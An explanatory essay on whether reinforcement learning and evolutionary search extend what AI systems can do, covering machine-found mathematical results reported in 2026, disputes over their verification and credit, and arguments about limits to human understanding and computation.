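Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

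In one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and reduced the range of problems it could solve. By contrast, a model that imitated a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model.

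Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. There is weaker evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning, because that comparison used only two problems.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion later in 2025. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and tried to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. It improved most on the tasks that the base model was worst at, and it kept improving with more training. The base model may have had less practice at the logic puzzles than at mathematics, which would have left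 more room for improvement.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text, so in a sense it can already produce every solution. But if a solution has a one in a million chance per attempt, 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training raises that chance to 1%, 256 attempts will find it 92% of the time, which makes it new to anyone who needs it. Yue and colleagues' test would have counted such a gain as a new ability, so it is more significant that they found so few.

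Later results depend on how training begins and what help the model receives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test whose results agree with those of Yue and colleagues. The trained model scored 2.1 points higher than its base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on unfinished base models improved results with both one attempt and 32 attempts. When the models had first learned to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning only made solutions they could already produce more likely.

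*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That is a large improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to show whether the base model would eventually catch up, since base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with methods that make a model's likeliest answers even likelier. Reinforcement learning, which checks the answers, worked better, so the reward does add information. However, those scores are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the model could solve more kinds of problem.

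Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of how to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability, provided worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result suggests that a model needs very few successes on a hard type of problem before reinforcement learning can build on them. It doesn't show that a model can discover new ideas from nothing, because a teacher supplied the first ones.

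### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search applies Campbell's idea most directly. It usually leaves the language model unchanged and improves a collection of programs. FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, January 2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) work this way. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem in words, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate.

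*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. The language model changes some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator runs the new versions, and the system keeps the best and repeats the cycle. Keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the collection with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One keeps separate populations of programs, like animals on different islands. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each type, so an unusual program competes only with others like it.

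FunSearch's best-known result is on the problem of finding the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications, applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. That saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when a large grid is divided into smaller ones, reaching about 12% for grids with 4,096 rows and columns, which can be divided by four six times. Anyone can check the method with algebra, without knowing why the language model suggested it.

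The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

Writing the evaluator is the hard part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Experts have to express in code their tacit sense of what counts as a solution, though they don't have to explain how to find one. They may take a requirement for granted and notice it only when a program violates it. They also revise the evaluator as results come in, much as Picasso revised his standards from sketch to sketch.

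### Searching without a goal

A score can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot has to get through a maze and is rewarded for being close to the exit. If a dead end runs beside the exit, the search will keep selecting robots that drive into it, because the correct route first leads away from the exit. Creative work has the same problem when an early step toward a great idea looks worse than a finished but mediocre one.

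Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal. In their maze experiments, the program recorded where each robot stopped and rewarded it for stopping far from where earlier robots had. Once earlier robots had reached the easy places, only robots with better navigation could reach new ones. In a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in only three.

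Novelty search's success depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, novelty search rarely found the exit, because robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off. Fiction presents an extreme form of this problem, because a program could produce new strings of meaningless words forever. Someone also has to decide which differences count. A search that compared where robots stopped would behave very differently from one that compared how often they turned left. MAP-Elites is a compromise that searches for many types of solution and keeps the best of each.

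### Which fields have a verifier

A verifier suitable for training must be quick, inexpensive to run, and hard to satisfy without doing good work. The table compares how well verifiers in different fields meet these conditions.

| Field | Available check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The result of the game | Whether the play was beautiful |
| Formal mathematics | A program that checks each step of a proof | Whether the theorem is interesting |
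| Algorithms and software | Tests, running time and memory use | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Engineering and drug design | Simulation, then a physical test | Errors in the simulation, and costs outside the test |
| Experimental science | Experiments | Which questions are worth asking |
| Jokes, advertising and popular music | Audience reactions and sales | Work that people learn to like later |
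| Fiction, poetry and painting | Raters and critics | Any standard independent of taste |

Machine training has advanced furthest in the first three fields, which have usable verifiers. In engineering and science, real-world tests are reliable but slow. A program can score a million algorithms in a day, whereas a laboratory may need months to test a few dozen drugs, so most selection has to rely on simulations or expert judgement.

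Audience reactions are measurable, but they measure preference. Training a system on sales would reward familiar work, just as training on raters' choices does. A program can check that a sonnet has 14 lines and the right rhymes, but a poor sonnet can pass. Developers can still make progress by choosing better judges and protecting variety, but the result will depend on whose taste they use, however much computation they add.

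Even mathematics requires taste in choosing problems, because a proof checker will accept countless true statements that don't interest mathematicians, such as sums of large numbers. Mathematicians usually choose problems partly by a sense of what is deep or promising that they can't fully explain.

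## How far machines could exceed human imagination

A machine's result might be "beyond human imagination" because people wanted it but had never managed to produce it, because nobody would have thought of looking for it, or because nobody could understand it, even with a patient explanation. Machines have produced results that people had failed to reach, and there is fair evidence that they sometimes find things people weren't looking for. Nobody has shown that any machine's result is permanently beyond human understanding, although nobody yet understands a proof that appeared in November 2026.

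### Results that nobody had produced

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether machines can exceed human imagination, because people have tried to solve them and failed. The test only works if the problems really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, didn't know about.

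Bloom later helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Models must write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a small program check every logical step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, counting solutions by anyone at any cost. Many of those came from a single OpenAI release.

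That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Outside mathematicians have checked only part of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after the release and has revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of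 the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify, an error-finding system that Liu and collaborators promote, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined. Mistakes can range from slips to fatal gaps, so the 11 results may still be true.

The table shows where the largest claims stood at the end of November 2026.

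| Claim | Support so far | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow with an outside force can break down (Navier–Stokes; OpenAI, September) | Lean proof of about 230,000 lines | The written proof differs from the Lean one; others claim credit |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI and Anthropic, October) | A disproof from each company | Independent review |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | Lean proof of about a million lines; five physicists accept it | Whether it proves what the prize problem asks |
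| The Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude, November) | Lean proof of 17 million lines; several independent checks | Nobody understands the proof |
| Fluid flow can break down without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Lean library of about 600,000 lines | Independent checks; the numerical part is unpublished |

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI released in August. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge has since found a related problem with the September proof, whose Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two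 different proofs.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is about whether OpenAI proved the right statement. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists, which is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the Lean proof does not solve that half of the problem, even if it contains no errors.

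The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the important ones lie on a single line. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts made the weaker claim that none of them lie beyond another line further out. The November proof of the full hypothesis also proves this weaker claim, whether or not the manuscript's own argument is sound.

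Some of these results needed more work rather than more imagination. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

### Who found the enzymes first

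Outside mathematics, it is harder to establish who discovered something first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.

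Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replies that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't access those conversations, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

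Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups can make the same discovery independently. In Boden's terms, the discovery would then be new to Claude but not to the world. Outsiders can't settle the question without Anthropic's training records and the exact prompts, which its researchers didn't publish. Either way, if Mestre's account is accurate, people had already found the system, and Anthropic's scientists had told the agents what kind of enzyme to look for. The agents' advantage was speed, because this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Nobody yet knows what the sequences do.

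### Results that nobody would have looked for

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators. The part of AlphaGo trained on human games to predict what people would play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search, guided by what it had learned from playing against itself, rated the move highly, and it won the game.

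AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing Move 37 at about one in 10,000, which makes the move very unusual but not unimaginable. In the fourth game, Lee won after playing a move that AlphaGo had given about the same chance. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a machine can find excellent moves that nearly every expert would overlook, but not that people are unable to think of such moves.

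Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. They also soon played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The players may have copied some of the new moves from the programs, but they could evidently use the ideas once they had seen them.

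In mathematics, the best example is probably Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Erdős thought that for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grew only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, so they had little reason to search for an arrangement with many more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found one using algebraic number theory, a subject that seems to have little to do with arranging points on a surface. Liu reports that nine mathematicians then checked the argument and explained it to others.

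People can easily exaggerate how unexpected a result was. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been a standard assumption that hundreds of papers relied on. But according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams had doubted it for years and felt vindicated when OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs.

Sometimes the machine seems to have chosen the question as well. Some of the questions answered in the October manuscripts were very specific or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had, but OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. Anthropic describes a clearer case, in which Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis and didn't settle it, but arrived at another result about the Riemann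 zeta function. Claude then offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-generated proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with human ones, recording which earlier results each proof relies on. The AI and human proofs were more likely to differ for propositions with more complex proofs. This suggests that a machine may prove even a theorem people already know in a way they wouldn't have chosen, although a different choice of lemmas isn't always more imaginative.

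### A proof that nobody understands

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks before announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

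Enter.co's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the main theorems depended only on standard axioms, and an independent rebuild on an isolated computer reproduced the exported proof exactly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof checker Lean has had bugs, but different programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

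Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. Alpöge admits he published it before mastering the surrounding mathematics. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to read the code and would probably forget the early parts before finishing.

Computers had already produced proofs too long for people to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to show that four colors are enough for any map. People understood the strategy, which was to reduce the problem to a finite list of cases and have the computer check them. Mathematicians don't yet understand the strategy of the Riemann proof, but they may eventually, since they have had the code for only a few days and are already trying to turn it into shorter explanations.

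Chess offers a better candidate for something that nobody can understand, and producing it took no intelligence. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored the best move in each position. One of these positions is a forced win that takes 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier, shorter example that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner. There may be no idea behind the moves to understand, only an enormous table. Incomprehensible work is therefore weak evidence of a superior mind, because a simple program with enough memory and time can produce it.

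People can learn at least some of the patterns that stronger programs use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that influenced its choices but were missing from human games. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves for some of them, and did better on new positions of the same kind.

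Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. More importantly here, Schut and colleagues discarded any patterns the weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people and teachable, but not that all of it is.

The mathematics of October 2026 also looks at least partly teachable. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 groups of OpenAI's results and extracted constructions and methods that mathematicians might use elsewhere, but did not certify the proofs. Within weeks of the disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, other researchers had worked out many of their consequences. Readers still don't understand some of the manuscripts, but this may be because they are badly written. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians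 in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin.

### Whether anything is beyond understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may never be able to understand some theories. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts that the theory requires. A rat can't grasp physics, and we have no reason to assume that evolution gave people the ability to understand everything. McGinn thought that human minds might be closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

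The best reply to McGinn, from Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry in 2017, is that people can understand things they can't picture. Nobody can visualize curved four-dimensional space, but physicists describe it with equations, predict what will happen in it and teach it to students. Writing, diagrams and computers, which rats lack, extend what a mind can represent. Our bafflement about consciousness is therefore a poor reason to conclude that we'll never explain it. Our tools may still not reach everything, so some problems could be closed to us, but this would be very hard to demonstrate because a closed problem would look the same to us as one that nobody has solved yet.

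David Deutsch thinks that minds able to follow rules differ only in speed and memory. He holds that people are universal explainers, so with enough time and memory we could follow any explanation a machine could have.

However, some short, provable statements have no proof short enough for anyone to read. Suppose we could always calculate, from the length of a statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement had a proof by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this, so we can't always calculate such a maximum. Better axioms or concepts can shorten some of the long proofs enormously, but not all of them. Deutsch could answer that a trillion-page proof with no shorter structure is a calculation, not an explanation. That would protect his claim by changing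 it, because almost nothing that people couldn't grasp would then count as an explanation. His condition of "enough time and memory" might also require more time than the age of the universe.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests that there may be mental talents that no person has, and that a system with no more computing power than a human brain could gain enormously from having them. This idea, which he calls quality superintelligence, doesn't require anything to be out of reach in principle. People who can't recognize faces give some idea of what it is like to lack such a talent. Their thinking isn't slow in general, but they have to identify people by hair, clothes or voice, while others recognize a face at once.

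The same example supports the best reply to Bostrom, that people usually find a way around a missing talent. Someone who can't recognize faces can still identify a friend, and a person who lacks some unknown mathematical sense might reach the same theorem by a longer route. Language and writing may also have been a threshold that a species needs to cross only once, though we don't know whether there is another above it. But a very long workaround may be useless in practice, so Bostrom could be right about what machines will be able to do even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually understand.

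The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that advanced AI will be unexplainable and incomprehensible. A complete explanation of a decision by a network with a trillion adjustable values has to include those values and how they interacted, which is more than any person could take in, and a shorter explanation leaves something out. He concluded that, for some decisions, no explanation can be both fully accurate and understandable.

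An explanation can be useful and support reliable predictions without being complete, as long as it keeps the parts that matter for some purpose. A mechanic can understand a car engine, for example, with an account that leaves out nearly all of its atoms. For most purposes, this is a good reply to the claim that understanding requires a complete account. But somebody has to decide which details matter, and a person who can't follow the full account may be unable to tell whether a simple explanation has left out the important one.

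### How much room there is above people

How far a machine can surpass people also depends on the task. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta finished a calculation showing that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, usually considered the best human player, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Even a machine with unlimited computing power would have drawn most of its games against him.

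In the weather, what limits forecasts is how quickly small errors grow. If errors double every 1.5 days, measuring the starting conditions F times more accurately extends the forecast by

1.5 × log₂(F) days

before the error reaches its old size. A tenfold improvement buys about 5 days. A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings, so it buys about 15 days, and a millionfold improvement buys 30. Each extra day costs more than the one before it.

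Even this is probably too generous. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from detailed weather models that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend forecasts by up to five days, which agrees with the formula. But errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster and spread to larger ones, and the team put the ultimate limit for everyday mid-latitude forecasts at around two weeks. A cleverer forecaster could improve the equations or find better places for the instruments, but it would still need the measurements.

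Many search problems have no known fast method. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to assign true or false to each of n variables so that every condition on a list is satisfied, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods existed before October 2026, but their running times still multiplied by at least a fixed factor with every added variable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth.

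OpenAI and Anthropic each found one that does. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give its running time as 2 to a power proportional to

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

The factor after n shrinks as the problem grows, which refutes the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. For a million variables, it is still about 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no grid-based algorithm of the type it studies would give an advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Nobody could write down a problem that large, because the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

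Brunner and colleagues show that most of the consequences still follow, with only a tiny loss, from an older and slightly weaker assumption that has not been refuted, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. The limit on what any machine could do has therefore barely changed. But the older assumption is also unproven, and experts had relied on the stronger one for 25 years before machines refuted it. The older assumption also concerns the worst cases, while practical problems often have a structure that programs can exploit. Existing programs solve some of these problems with millions of variables.

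Physics sets firmer limits. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. A system with available energy E can change state at most 2E ÷ (πħ) times per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all of its mass became usable energy, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would also reach hundreds of millions of degrees, so real machines will stay far below this speed.

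That is about 5 × 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. In a search that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices, this advantage would let the machine handle about 119 more choices than the brain in the same time. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, which is fewer than an exhaustive search over 400 choices would need. Solving larger problems of this kind requires finding a pattern in them, and there may be no pattern to find, however powerful the hardware.

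### Measuring the distance

A hardware figure can't measure how far a machine exceeds people, because the same improvement raises performance by different amounts in different tasks. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold improvement, based on the trends and assumptions already described.

| Task | What improves a thousandfold | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers, for a perfect player | Computing power | None |
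| Trying every yes-or-no combination | Computing power | 10 more choices |
| Chess | Computing power | About 730 Elo points, if the trend continues |
| Weather forecasting | Accuracy of the starting measurements | 15 days at most |

Elo points, choices and days can't be added up because they have no common unit. Ranking the 2026 results by cost would not rank them by how far they exceed human ability either. OpenAI reportedly spent about $15 million on the September fluid-flow proof, while its average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of those cheaper results may turn out to contain better ideas, and a large bill can mean that a model searched inefficiently.

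Comparing results directly measures ability better than computing power or emulation speed does, even when people can't understand how the results were produced. Chess programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and their developers rank them by playing them against one another. These ratings don't show how far the best program is from perfect play, and it's uncertain how much stronger the programs are than human players because they rarely play people.

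A weak examiner can also check some claims by a much stronger mind. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir completed a proof that an examiner with an ordinary computer can test a claim by a machine with unlimited computing power about who would win a very complicated game, provided the game's length is reasonably limited. The examiner asks a series of questions, using random numbers that the machine can't predict. If the claim is false, the machine's answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The examiner doesn't have to understand the winning strategy or even play the game well.

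Methods like this require a precise question with a definite answer, and, like proof checkers, they can't show whether a theorem is important. To judge importance, mathematicians usually want to see why the theorem is true and what else its ideas could be used for. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would have preferred a person to disprove it and explain their thinking. He fears that people may be left mainly verifying what machines discover. Impagliazzo, Williams and Ramamohan Paturi are helping organize a review of the disproofs, but they warned that their involvement in examining OpenAI's disproof shouldn't count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

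People could also score a machine by what its work lets them do. A theory of materials that nobody understands might still predict which alloys will crack, and engineers could test the predictions. A trial can show whether a drug works even if nobody can follow the reasoning that led to it. But these scores are only as general as the tests, and a method that nobody understands may fail in a situation the testers didn't think to include.

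If a machine wrote a novel too subtle for any human reader, people would have no proof to check, game to play or prediction to test. They might find the novel dull or confusing, and they would give it the same low score as a bad book, which would be correct by any standard they could apply.
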